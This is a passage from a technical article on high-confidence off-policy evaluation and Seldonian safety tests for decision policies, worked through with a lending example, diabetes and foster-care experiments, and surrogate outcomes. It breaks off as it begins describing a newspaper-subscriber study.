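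Suppose the lender finds that at most 2% of applicants would end at 11 or below, and at most 7% at 40 or below. The worst distribution for the average puts 2% of people at 0, 5% just above 11 and the other 93% just above 40. It gives these lower bounds:

- for the average, 0.05 × 11 + 0.93 × 40 = 37.75;
- for the 5th percentile, 11;
- for the average of the worst 5%, (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 11)/0.05 = 6.6.

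All three bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ, because they come from one band. Bounding four quantities separately would leave each with an allowed failure probability of only δ/4. Without the key point at 11, the worst 5% could all be at 0, and the CVaR bound would be useless. The upper bound on the variance is about 1,109, against a true value of 60.8, because neither limit rules out many people ending at 100.

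More key points make the band's steps finer, but each point gets a smaller share of δ and so a wider interval. Chandak and colleagues use about log n points, or roughly 12 for 100,000 records. They use 5% of the records to search for good positions for the points and the rest to compute the band. A lender that cares only about CVaR can search for positions that tighten the CVaR bound, which will tend to place more points in the lower tail.

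### How well the band works

The experiments used a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, a simulated recommender system, and a partially observable gridworld. The behaviour policies mixed a near-optimal policy with random actions, and each result came from 30 trials with δ = 0.05. For the mean, the band was competitive with the cut-off method of Thomas and colleagues, which was designed only to bound the mean. Bounds on variance and CVaR needed more data than bounds on the median. Bootstrap bounds were much tighter, but only approximate.

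Like other importance-sampling methods, this one needs recorded action probabilities and an old policy that had some chance of taking any action the new one might take. Its variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If the lender has to estimate the probabilities, it can still calculate estimates and bootstrap bounds, but it loses the guarantee. With recorded probabilities, the guarantee holds even if the old policy used information that the new one is not allowed to use, such as an applicant's race.

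If the population changes so that the new distribution function differs from the old one by at most ε at every value, widening the band by ε on each side keeps it valid. Tail constraints can tolerate only a very small ε. On the lender's scale, ε = 0.05 lowers the bound on the average by at most 5 points, but the widened band allows all of the worst 5% to be at 0. We cannot tell from the old records how large ε is.

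The band also describes the group as a whole. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) presents a method that predicts a range for each person's outcome from that person's features. With a finite sample, the guarantee holds on average across people, and it holds for people with particular features only in the limit of unlimited data.

### A bound for variance alone

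*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) bounds the variance of a candidate policy's return directly. It opens with an example in which the obvious estimate, the sample variance of the importance-weighted returns, fails. Action a always earns 1, action b always earns 0, and the candidate always takes a, so its return has variance 0. If the behaviour policy takes each action half the time, the weighted returns are 2 for a and 0 for b, and their sample variance averages 1 however many records there are.

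Their estimator uses the formula

variance = E[wG²] − (E[wG])².

Squaring a single estimate of the mean would be biased, because the square contains squared weights. The method instead splits the records in half, estimates the mean on each half, and multiplies the two results. The estimate is unbiased, though it can be negative. Since the variance is the mean of the squared outcome minus the square of the mean outcome, subtracting a lower bound on the second term from an upper bound on the first gives an upper bound on the variance.

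The subtraction can magnify small errors. For the lender's candidate, the two terms are 2,560.8 and 2,500. If the lender knew the first term exactly but could only show that the mean was at least 49.5, its upper bound on the variance would be 2,560.8 − 2,450.25 = 110.55, nearly twice the true value. In the experiments with the universal method, the band sometimes needed only a tenth as much data as this dedicated bound, probably because the second term squares the weights and the band does not. Squaring them worsens a variance that already grows exponentially.

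### What a thin tail costs

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) added a doubly robust estimate of the distribution for single decisions, and *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) extended it to sequences of decisions. In the second paper's tests on a cliff-walking task and a diabetes simulator, each with 200 steps, the extended estimate was more accurate than importance sampling. With very few records, a fitted model alone was sometimes more accurate than both.

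Errors in the estimated distribution can affect CVaR more than they affect the average. If F̂ is within ε of F everywhere and outcomes span a range D, the error in the average is at most Dε, while the error in CVaR can reach Dε/α. On the lender's scale, an error of 0.01 in F̂ moves the average by at most 1 point and the average of the worst 5% by up to 20 points.

Errors shrink with the square root of the number of records, so offsetting a 20-fold increase in error takes 400 times as many records. Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on any estimator's worst-case error. The worst case arises when the people with the worst outcomes have the largest weights, as might happen if the candidate policy often takes a dangerous action that the behaviour policy rarely took. If weights and outcomes are unrelated, the number of records needed is closer to 20 times as many.

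When bad outcomes are high costs, the lender can estimate the share of people above each value directly, or estimate the share below and subtract it from 1. The two estimates differ because the weights rarely add up to exactly n. On the cliff-walking task, estimating the share above directly was far more accurate for CVaR.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit the distribution with a neural network in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*. They show that this method can estimate the whole distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need to estimate only the average.

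### What the lender gives up by leaving averages

**Unbiased estimates.** Variance, quantiles and CVaR are nonlinear functions of F, so putting an unbiased F̂ into their formulas generally gives a biased result. Suppose the lender approves 20 people and uses the lowest outcome as its estimate for the worst 5%. With probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, none of the 20 ends at 12 and the estimate is 52. The estimate averages 26, but the true value is 12. The band is still valid because its guarantee is about F itself.

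Most reinforcement learning relies on the ordinary Bellman equation, which makes the value of a state the average of what can follow from it. CVaR does not average in this way. Under the lender's candidate, the worst 4% of applicants are all approved ones who end at 12, so the CVaR at that level is 12. Taking the worst 4% of approved applicants and the worst 4% of refused ones separately, then computing the weighted average, gives 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 50 = 19.6.

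The calculation works if the size of the tail can differ between branches. Here the worst 4% overall consists of the worst 5% of approved applicants and none of the refused ones. In 2015 Chow and colleagues built a widely used algorithm on this idea, which includes the current tail size in the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when an algorithm uses it to find the best one. The algorithm picks the best actions for each way of dividing the tail and then takes the worst division, whereas the correct calculation fixes a policy first and then takes the worst division for that policy.

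*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that the resulting value can be higher than the policy's true CVaR but never lower, so a policy could seem to satisfy a tail constraint that it violates. The paper also constructs a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every initial tail size, and it advises training for the tail size that matters.

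Hau and colleagues give a correct recursion for quantiles, and Huang and colleagues use one for the whole return distribution of a fixed policy. An algorithm can also optimise CVaR by including the return so far in the state, although this makes the state space much larger.

**Policies that look only at the current state.** Suppose a customer gains 0 or 10 in the first year with equal probability. In the second year, the bank can offer a safe product that adds 5, or a risky one that adds 0 or 12 with equal probability. The worst-off quarter of customers must gain at least 5 on average.

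If the bank can't see the first year's result, it must always offer the safe product, and the average total is 10. If it can see the result, it offers the risky product only to customers who have already gained 10. The worst quarter of outcomes still averages 5, and the overall average rises to 10.5.

### Objectives that depend on time spent in each state

The ordinary return is a weighted sum of state-action frequencies. Convex reinforcement learning replaces this sum with a convex function of the frequencies, as *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes. The agent might have to match an expert's pattern of visits, for example, or spread its time evenly over all states.

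Averaging before applying a curved function can give a different result from averaging afterward. Suppose the harm from debt grows with the square of the share of time a customer spends in it. Under one policy, every customer is in debt 20% of the time. Under another, a fifth of customers are always in debt and the rest never are. The average share is 0.2 under both policies, and squaring it gives 0.04. But squaring each customer's share first and then averaging gives 0.04 under the first policy and 0.2 under the second.

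Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most research optimises the first calculation, which is right only for an average over infinitely many runs. They prove that the loss from using it when the real objective averages over n runs is at most

4LT √(2S ln(4T/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L measures how steeply the objective changes, T is the number of steps and S the number of states. There is no loss for ordinary returns, or for those returns with a limit on expected cost. For imitation, exploration and risk-averse objectives, there can be.

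If harm depends on each customer's own time in debt, each customer is a single run and n = 1, even if the bank has a million customers. A large n is appropriate only when the objective concerns the total, such as the share of the bank's whole portfolio in default.

In three small simulated problems, Mutti and colleagues compared the best policy for a single run (n = 1) with the best policy for infinitely many runs. In the six-step exploration problem, the single-run policy used a record of where it had been to spread its time evenly in every run. The other policy chose at random and sometimes spread its time unevenly. In a five-step investment problem, the single-run policy did better because it adjusted its risk to how its investments had turned out so far.

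Finding such policies takes a lot of computation, because in general the state must contain the whole history. With 10 states and 24 monthly decisions, there are 10²⁴ possible sequences of states. Evaluating a given policy is simpler. The bank can calculate the squared share for each recorded customer, multiply it by the weight for that customer's whole trajectory, and apply the bounds for averages. Marginalised weights would not work, because they recover only the average frequencies and would give 0.04 for both debt policies.

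### Harm too rare to appear in the records

Some constraints concern events that should almost never happen, such as a loan that leads to the loss of a home. Suppose the lender wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 0.001, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 at

n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

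So the lender needs about 3,000 harm-free cases, even if it runs the policy itself. If one harm occurs, it needs about 4,740 cases, and if two occur, about 6,290. It has to decide in advance how many cases to use and how many harms to accept.

Many safe policies will fail this test. If the true rate of harm is 0.0005, half the limit, the chance of no harm in 2,995 cases is only 22%. At a rate of 0.0001, the chance is 74%.

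Records from another policy give less information. The candidate's harm rate is the average of w × 1{harm} over the behaviour policy's records, so it is at most the largest possible weight times the behaviour policy's harm rate. The number of harm-free records must therefore grow in proportion to that weight. For a lender that moves from an approval probability of 0.5 to 0.8:

| Source of the records | Largest possible weight | Harm-free records needed |
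|---|---|---|
| Candidate itself | 1 | 2,995 |
| Old policy, 1 decision | 1.6 | about 4,800 |
| Old policy, 10 decisions | 110 | about 330,000 |
| Old policy, 20 decisions | 12,089 | about 36 million |

General-purpose bounds can need far more records. For one decision, the empirical Bernstein inequality would need about 13,800 harm-free records, and Hoeffding's inequality would need about 3.8 million. The t and bootstrap methods give an upper bound of exactly zero whenever no record contains a harm.

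The calculation also assumes that the lender notices every harm. If its follow-up survey detects only half of them, the lender has to show that the detected rate is below 0.0005, which takes about 6,000 cases with no detected harm under the candidate itself.

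## Choosing a policy and testing it before use

The bounds described so far assume that the lender chose the policy independently of the records, but most lenders want an algorithm to search for a good policy. If the algorithm calculated a lower bound for each of 1,000 policies and returned the policy with the highest bound, it would tend to pick one whose bound was too high by chance.

A Seldonian algorithm returns an unacceptable solution with probability at most δ, and it may return no solution. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), named these algorithms after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

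### Choosing on one part of the records and testing on the other

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound U on the candidate's g, with failure probability δ. This is the safety test.
4. Return the candidate if U is zero or below. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

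In the second step, the algorithm predicts the test's result for each policy it considers, because the most profitable policy that seems to satisfy the constraint often does so only narrowly and then fails the test. To make this prediction, it takes the average and spread of the weighted outcomes from the first part of the data and calculates how wide the margin of error will be with the number of records in the second part.

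These predictions tend to be optimistic, because the search favours policies that did well on the first part of the data by luck. To compensate, ELF, the algorithm of Weber and colleagues, doubles the predicted margin of error, a factor based on experience rather than a proof.

Suppose the lender has 3,000 records from group A, and uses 1,000 to choose a policy and 2,000 to test it. It earns more from policies that approve fewer people in the group. If the first 1,000 records are typical, the normal approximation with δ = 0.05 gives these predictions:

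| Approval probability | True average | Predicted lower bound | Bound with doubled margin | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.482 | 0.463 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.518 | 0.495 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.534 | 0.509 | 99% |

With the ordinary margin, the lender would choose an approval probability of 0.6 and have only an even chance of passing the test. With the doubled margin, it chooses 0.8 and almost always passes, although 0.7 would have been more profitable and would probably have passed too.

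If no policy seems likely to pass, ELF's search ranks policies by how close they come to passing, which gives it a direction in which to improve.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let D₁ be the records used for choosing, D₂ the records used for testing, and c the candidate. The choice of c depends only on D₁, and D₂ is independent of D₁. For the purposes of the test, c is therefore a policy fixed in advance, and the bound works as usual:

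Pr(g(c) > U | D₁) ≤ δ.

This is true whatever D₁ contains, so it is also true on average over D₁:

Pr(g(c) > U) ≤ δ.

The algorithm makes an error only if c is unacceptable and passes the test, which means that g(c) > 0 and U ≤ 0. In that case g(c) > U, which happens with probability at most δ, so the probability of an error is also at most δ. Returning No Solution Found is never an error, because the problem definition sets g(No Solution Found) = 0.

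The proof makes no assumption about how the lender found the candidate, which could come from a neural network, a committee or a guess. A poor search makes the algorithm return No Solution Found more often, but it cannot raise the probability of error above δ. The guarantee does rely on every assumption behind the bound, including independent records, support and stationarity. If the test uses an approximate bound, such as one based on Student's t, the algorithm is only "quasi-Seldonian".

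With several constraints, the candidate must pass a test for each one. Weber and colleagues state their guarantee for each constraint separately, but the same argument gives a joint guarantee. If the candidate violates the constraint for one group, the algorithm can return it only if it wrongly passes that group's test. With two constraints at δ = 0.1, the chance of returning a model that violates either is at most 10%, not 20%. The lender has to divide δ between the groups only if it wants to claim that both bounds hold at once.

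An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would satisfy the guarantee, but it would not be consistent. An algorithm is consistent if, whenever an acceptable policy exists, its probability of returning one approaches 1 as the number of records grows. Weber and colleagues prove this for ELF under three main assumptions: similar models have similar costs, the measured loss converges to the true loss, and at least one model satisfies the constraint by some margin. A policy exactly at the threshold would pass only about 5% of the time at δ = 0.05, however many records the lender had, so ELF searches for models whose predicted bound on g is slightly below zero.

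Consistency does not say how many records are enough, or that the returned policy is the best acceptable one.

### From protecting the return to protecting anything measurable

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) used this procedure with only one kind of constraint, which requires the new policy's expected return to reach a chosen baseline, such as the old policy's return. They used a fifth of the records to choose the policy and the rest to test it.

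With few records, their search often found policies that looked excellent in the first part and then failed the test. To prevent this, they restricted the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one:

mixture = α × new policy + (1 − α) × old policy.

A lender whose old policy approves half of all applicants could, with α = 0.6, set any approval probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and no importance weight would exceed 1.6. The algorithm picks α by cross-validation, repeatedly choosing a policy on most of the first part of the data and checking it on the rest of that part.

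On the mountain car task, the version with a guaranteed bound could improve the policy with 900 trajectories, or with 400 if it used mixtures. Across all the tasks, versions with a bootstrap bound sometimes needed as few as 50. The rate of false passes on mountain car was below 0.6%, compared with a permitted 5%. No false passes occurred on a small grid task or in a digital marketing simulation, although the marketing result came from only ten trials.

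Thomas and colleagues (2019) separate the constraint from the objective, so the user chooses what to maximise and, independently, what counts as undesirable behaviour. Users need to be able to recognise a bad outcome, but they don't need to know which policies cause it. For example, they could score each recorded sequence of decisions −1 if it ended badly and 0 otherwise, and require that a new policy not lower the average score.

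The paper also applies the same framework to predictions, using data on 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05, with a probability of about 95%. But that constraint doesn't cover what happens to students after the predictions are made. The paper's insulin experiment is closer to the lender's problem because it constrains the consequences of actions.

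### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over the years, and too much can make it dangerously low within hours. The policy in the experiment calculated each dose as

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR,

where CF and CR are two settings that a doctor must adjust for each patient. The aim was to improve the settings without making low blood sugar more common.

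All the patients were computer simulations. The main experiment used one simulated adult from a program that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The adult ate three meals a day, with random sizes and times. The old policy drew new settings at random each day, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15, which gave the algorithm evidence about different settings.

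The objective penalised both high and low blood sugar and counted low readings twice as heavily. The constraint covered only low blood sugar, with δ = 0.05.

Thomas and colleagues gave the algorithm 27 alternative policies, each of which drew settings from a quarter of the original range. Because the list was fixed in advance, the algorithm could test all 27 on the same records, without splitting them, by dividing δ among the bounds. It also needed a bound on the old policy's result, so each of the 28 bounds had a failure probability of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The bounds used Student's t, which makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian.

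For comparison, a second algorithm chose whichever alternative had the highest estimated return, without a safety test. Each algorithm ran in 200 trials, with between 5 and 365 days of data. The results were:

- The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes returned a new policy after one month of data, and always did after about five.
- The comparison algorithm often made low blood sugar more common when it had little data, even though its objective penalised low readings. With about 75 days of data, its choices were safe in roughly 95% of trials. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return new policies frequently at about the same point.

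With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate for this simulated patient is probably below 1.5%. The safety test also required little extra data.

The constraint protected the patient only against the harm it covered, and the new policies often increased the time spent with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues constrained that time instead, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. This was correct, because each of the 27 alternatives either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the return. In tests on ten simulated adults with four different constraints, the failure rate also stayed well below 5%.

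Each record covered a single day, so the outcome of a policy was available to the algorithm by the evening, whereas the lender has to wait two years.

### ELF and delayed outcomes

Weber and colleagues applied the procedure to delayed outcomes of classifiers. Their foster-care experiment used two US datasets. The classifier used five facts about a person's education and work to predict whether they would have a full-time job after leaving care. The researchers resampled the job labels so that they depended on race as well as the five facts.

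The datasets did not show how a prediction affected anyone later, so the researchers generated the delayed outcome themselves:

outcome = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random noise,

where the prediction is 1 for "will have a job" and 0 otherwise, and α here sets how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. The noise averaged 2 for White youth and 1 for Black youth. The main experiment used α = 0.9. Each person received one prediction and had one outcome, so the experiment did not test a series of decisions.

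For each group, a constraint with δ = 0.1 required the average outcome to be at least as high as under the existing classifier. Another constraint required an accuracy of at least 75%. ELF used 60% of the records to choose a model and the other 40% to test it with a t bound.

The researchers ran 500 trials for each number of records and checked the returned models on a much larger dataset. ELF never returned a model that violated either constraint. It returned a model in 91% of trials with 4,096 records and in none with fewer than 1,000.

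The methods compared with ELF included ordinary logistic regression and several that enforced static fairness criteria, such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. Their models always violated the constraint for Black youth, and often or always violated the other constraint. With 1,000 records, their accuracy was above 90%, compared with 83% for ELF, but the difference shrank as the number of records grew.

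Lower values of α made the effect of a prediction harder to distinguish from noise. ELF then returned No Solution Found more often, and its accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 84%, but it still never returned an unacceptable model.

The formula for the outcome makes this task much simpler than a real one. In each group, the average outcome is α times the share of people with a positive prediction, plus a constant. The constraint therefore requires the new classifier to predict "will have a job" at least as often in each group as the old one did. The other methods failed because they did not include this requirement. The experiment shows that ELF can learn to satisfy it from records alone, and that meeting static criteria does not guarantee meeting it. The experiment does not show how well ELF works when the same decision helps some people and harms others, or when real outcomes arrive years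 later.

### When the threshold is also an estimate

The proof for ELF assumes that the threshold τ is a fixed number. In the experiment, τ was the average outcome over all the records, including those used in the test. The proof does not cover this case because the bound accounts for error in the new policy's estimated average but not in τ.

The effect depends on where τ comes from. Suppose savings grow with probability 0.5 whether or not a loan is approved. Every policy then has the same average as the current one, so a candidate that approves with probability 0.8 is exactly at the threshold. The test should pass it at most 5% of the time. A policy slightly below the threshold would pass at almost the same rate.

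| Source of τ | Chance that the candidate passes |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5% |
| Average over all records, with 40% of them in the test | 3% |
| Average over the test records only | 0.5% |
| Average over a separate sample as large as the test | 9.5% |

The real failure rate can be almost twice δ when the two averages come from different people, because the errors in the averages add up. If both averages come from the same people, a lucky sample raises both, and the errors partly cancel.

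ELF's choice, in the second row, is cautious here. For a given candidate and a large sample, it is cautious for any yes-or-no outcome. For other outcomes, its error rate can exceed δ if the variance of outcomes under the candidate is less than half the variance under the current policy.

A lender that wants to show an improvement on its current policy can avoid the problem by testing the difference directly. The candidate's improvement is estimated by averaging (w − 1)Y over the test records, where w is the importance weight and Y is the outcome. The lender then needs a lower bound on the improvement of at least zero, and the standard proof applies.

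This method also needs less data. In the original lending example, where loans help, the lower bound reaches zero with about 133 typical records. With a fixed threshold of 0.50, the lender needs 366. If it calculated separate bounds for the two policies, as in the insulin experiment, it would need about 1,530.

### The chance that a returned policy is bad

A policy that passes a test at δ = 0.05 can still have more than a 5% chance of being unacceptable. That chance depends on how many of the candidates are good and how often the good ones pass.

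Suppose that 100 lenders run the procedure and 90 of them choose an unacceptable candidate. If 5% of the bad candidates pass the test and 30% of the good ones do, the results are:

| Candidate | Number | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 90 | 4.5 |
| Acceptable | 10 | 3 |

Only 4.5% of the lenders end up with an unacceptable policy, so the guarantee holds. But 60% of the returned policies (4.5 of 7.5) are unacceptable. If 90 of the candidates had been acceptable instead, just under 2% of the returned policies (0.5 of 27.5) would be unacceptable.

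Nobody knows the share of good candidates in practice, but the return rate gives a limit:

Pr(unacceptable | returned) ≤ δ / Pr(returned).

In the example, the limit is 0.05/0.075, or 67%. For ELF with 4,096 records, it is 0.1/0.91, or 11%. A returned policy therefore deserves more trust if the procedure usually returns one. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, recommend reporting an estimate of this rate with every certificate. Their method certifies training data for simulated robots. Its overall rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8%, against a permitted 10%. But on one task it issued a certificate in under 1% of trials, and all of those certificates were false.

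### Testing until something passes

A lender that gets No Solution Found will want to try another candidate. If it makes 20 independent attempts at δ = 0.05 and all the candidates are unacceptable, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

If the attempts are not independent, the only general limit on the probability is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is true of any probability. Attempts are easy to overlook. Splitting the same records again at random counts as another attempt, and so does changing the outcome, the group or the follow-up period after a failed test.

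As with repeated checks of a single policy, the lender can divide δ by the number of attempts it plans. With 20 attempts, it would need about 1,065 typical records for the lower bound to reach 0.50, instead of 366. Every attempt can use the same test records, provided that the lender learns only whether each candidate passed. Its list of candidates is then effectively fixed in advance, and it tries each one only if the previous one fails. The guarantee no longer holds if the lender uses detailed test results to design the next candidate.

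Testing policies in a fixed order can avoid dividing δ among them. Haroon and Fleming use this method to choose how much training data to keep. To choose a policy this way, the lender uses the first part of its records to list policies, starting with the one most likely to pass. It tests them in order, each at the full δ, stops at the first failure and returns the last policy that passed. It can return an unacceptable policy only if the first unacceptable policy on the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

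The lender with 2,000 test records could test policies with approval probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, in that order. The 0.8 policy would very probably pass, and the more profitable 0.7 policy would have a 90% chance of passing. But if the first policy fails, the lender must stop, even if a later one would have passed.

Some organisations want to keep improving a policy as new records arrive. The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues gives an algorithm for this, Daedalus, which repeats the whole procedure. Daedalus discards its test records whenever it adopts a new policy. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so over k rounds the chance of adopting at least one unacceptable policy can be as high as kδ.

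A second version, Daedalus2, keeps the old test records. Its tests become more precise as records accumulate but are no longer independent of the candidates. Earlier test results determine which policies the algorithm adopts, and those policies produce new records that influence the next candidate. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting error to be small and recommend Daedalus2 in practice. Its error rates in their experiments were well below 5%, but the proof covers only the first version.

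### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

When the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the lender normally keeps its old policy. This counts as a success in the proof, even if the old policy is unacceptable. If the lender required an average of 0.55 and its current policy achieved 0.50, it could get No Solution Found every year and keep violating its own standard without the algorithm ever making an error. The 2019 paper notes that the framework may not suit problems where doing nothing is not an option.

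The lender can also keep the old policy for only some applicants. The best-known method of this kind, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (2019), counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If an action is too rare in a situation, the new policy gives it the same probability as the old policy did. For the other actions, the new policy follows a model fitted to the records.

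Suppose that 5% of applicants have almost no credit history, and that the old policy approved 2% of them and half of everyone else. Loans help both groups equally, and the lender is considering a new policy that approves each applicant with probability 0.8. An approved applicant with almost no credit history then has a weight of 0.8/0.02 = 40.

| Policy for applicants without a credit history | True average | Records needed |
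|---|---|---|
| Approve with probability 0.8 | 0.56 | about 1,058 |
| Keep the old approval probability of 0.02 | 0.552 | about 472 |

These figures again use the normal approximation and typical records. Leaving 5% of applicants under the old policy lowers the average slightly but more than halves the data needed. But those applicants gain nothing from the new policy, and the lender will learn as little about them in the next round as it did in this one.

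Baseline bootstrapping does not replace the safety test. The 2019 paper describes it and similar methods as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian algorithms for a single kind of harm, a fall in the main objective. If a lender used such a method to maximise profit, it would have no protection against a fall in savings. The lender could still use the old policy for rare cases when designing a candidate, and then test the candidate's effect on savings in the usual way.

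### Certificates that do not cover the final policy

Two methods from 2026 use the same statistical tools but give no guarantee for the policy that someone would eventually use.

Haroon and Fleming consider a robot that learns by imitating recorded episodes, some of which were unsafe. A model scores each episode for safety, and the robot learns only from those with high scores. The method sets the minimum score by checking whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded a cost budget. It then certifies, with a failure probability of 0.1, that at most 25% of the selected episodes were over budget.

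The certificate describes the training data, not the trained policy. On 15 simulated tasks, the method issued a certificate for only four, although the trained policies stayed within budget on 12. On one task where the policy exceeded its budget, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, well within the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained only on episodes within budget exceeded it on three of 20 tasks, because imitation is imperfect and many of those episodes were only just within budget.

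For a lender, the equivalent certificate would show that few of the past cases behind a new policy had ended badly, but not how applicants would fare under that policy. Certified data can still be useful for training different algorithms. When Haroon and Fleming retrained another algorithm on certified selections from the four tasks, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. They also calculated bounds on the policies' own average costs, but they had to run the policies first, which a lender with a two-year delay is trying to avoid.

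The other method controls buses that can leave their route to collect passengers. *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) starts with records from an existing policy and generates many slight variations of that policy. It uses the same records to calculate a 90% lower bound on each variation's performance, with the cut-off method for large weights. A neural network learns to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to maximize the predicted bound while staying close to the existing policy.

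In a simulation, the resulting policy served 63.5 passengers an hour on average in the worst 5% of cases. The existing policy served 57.1 and Daedalus 57.5. Kang and colleagues also tested the method in a detailed traffic simulation of a Chicago bus route, where performance improved steadily during training.

Kang and colleagues describe the improvement as guaranteed, but their procedure has no separate safety test. Each 90% bound is valid for a policy chosen in advance, whereas the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest bound. With 20 independent bounds, the chance that at least one is too high could reach 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. The bounds for similar policies tend to be wrong together, so the real figure is probably lower, but nobody has calculated it. The neural network's errors add to the problem, since the search will favour policies whose bounds the network overestimates. Kang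 and colleagues could obtain a valid guarantee by setting aside some of the records at the start and using them once, to test the final policy.

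## Deciding before the long-run outcome is known

The lender checks savings two years after each decision. If it needs a year to collect enough applicants, the last outcome arrives three years after the first decision, when the oldest records are already three years old. The lender has no records for a type of loan it has never offered, so it would have to make some of those loans and wait two years for the outcomes.

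A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of an outcome that is not yet known. For example, the lender could use balances after six months to predict savings after two years.

### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. Older records contain people's background features, surrogates and long-run outcomes, but need not show which action each person received. A recent trial contains the features, the surrogates and the actions, but no long-run outcomes yet. The method has three steps:

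1. In the older records, fit the average outcome for each combination of surrogates s and features x, μ(s,x) = E[Y | s, x]. This function is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for each person in the trial.
3. Estimate the effect of the action on the index, as if the index were the outcome.

The result equals the true long-run effect under three assumptions. The first is that the action in the trial is as good as random given the features, which holds if the lender randomises with known probabilities. The second is surrogacy, which means that among people with the same features and surrogates, the action carries no further information about the outcome. This is plausible if the action affects the outcome only through the surrogates. The third is comparability, which means that the link between surrogates and outcome is the same in both sets of data.

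The two data sets cannot show whether surrogacy is violated, because no record contains both the action and the long-run outcome. To check the method, Athey and colleagues used a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-run outcomes from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with an index fitted at three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, their estimate of the long-run effect on employment was close to the estimate from the actual outcomes, and its standard error was 35% smaller. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the outcome that the surrogates do not explain.

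Six quarters of data may be close to the minimum. In the same data, *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reports that two quarters of employment data violate surrogacy, while a test does not strongly reject surrogacy from six quarters onwards. Finding this out required the long-run outcomes, so Athey and colleagues propose a shared library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in several studies.

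### How an index can approve a harmful policy

Suppose the lender's surrogate is whether an applicant has a month's income in savings after six months. In the old records, savings grow over two years for 80% of applicants who meet this standard and 30% of those who don't, a difference of 0.5. Under the current policy, 40% meet it, so the average outcome is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50.

The lender now tries a new loan that moves part of the borrower's income into savings automatically. The share meeting the standard rises to 60%, and the index predicts an average of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60, a gain of 0.10. But the loan carries a fee that starts in month seven. The fee cuts 0.15 from the chance that savings grow, whatever the balance was at six months. The true average is 0.45, a change of −0.05, so the policy fails to meet the threshold of 0.50.

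| People under each policy | 95% interval for the predicted gain | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.079 to 0.121 | −0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.098 to 0.102 | −0.05 |

These intervals treat the difference of 0.5 as exact, and allowing for error in it would widen them a little. They cover only the chance variation in who met the standard, so more data makes the lender more certain of a wrong answer. In statistics, the surrogate paradox occurs when a policy improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

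Surrogacy can also fail even when the action has no direct effect on the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that unrecorded causes may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For instance, people with steady jobs are more likely both to have savings after six months and to keep saving afterwards. If meeting the standard itself raises the chance of growth by only 0.2, the new loan's effect through the surrogate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 instead of 0.10. Measuring more surrogates can capture more of the ways a loan affects savings, but it doesn't by itself remove this bias.

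### A test on newspaper subscribers

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) compares a policy learned from surrogates with one learned from the real outcome. The researchers worked with *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to offer discounts to the digital subscribers who would bring in more long-run revenue as a result.

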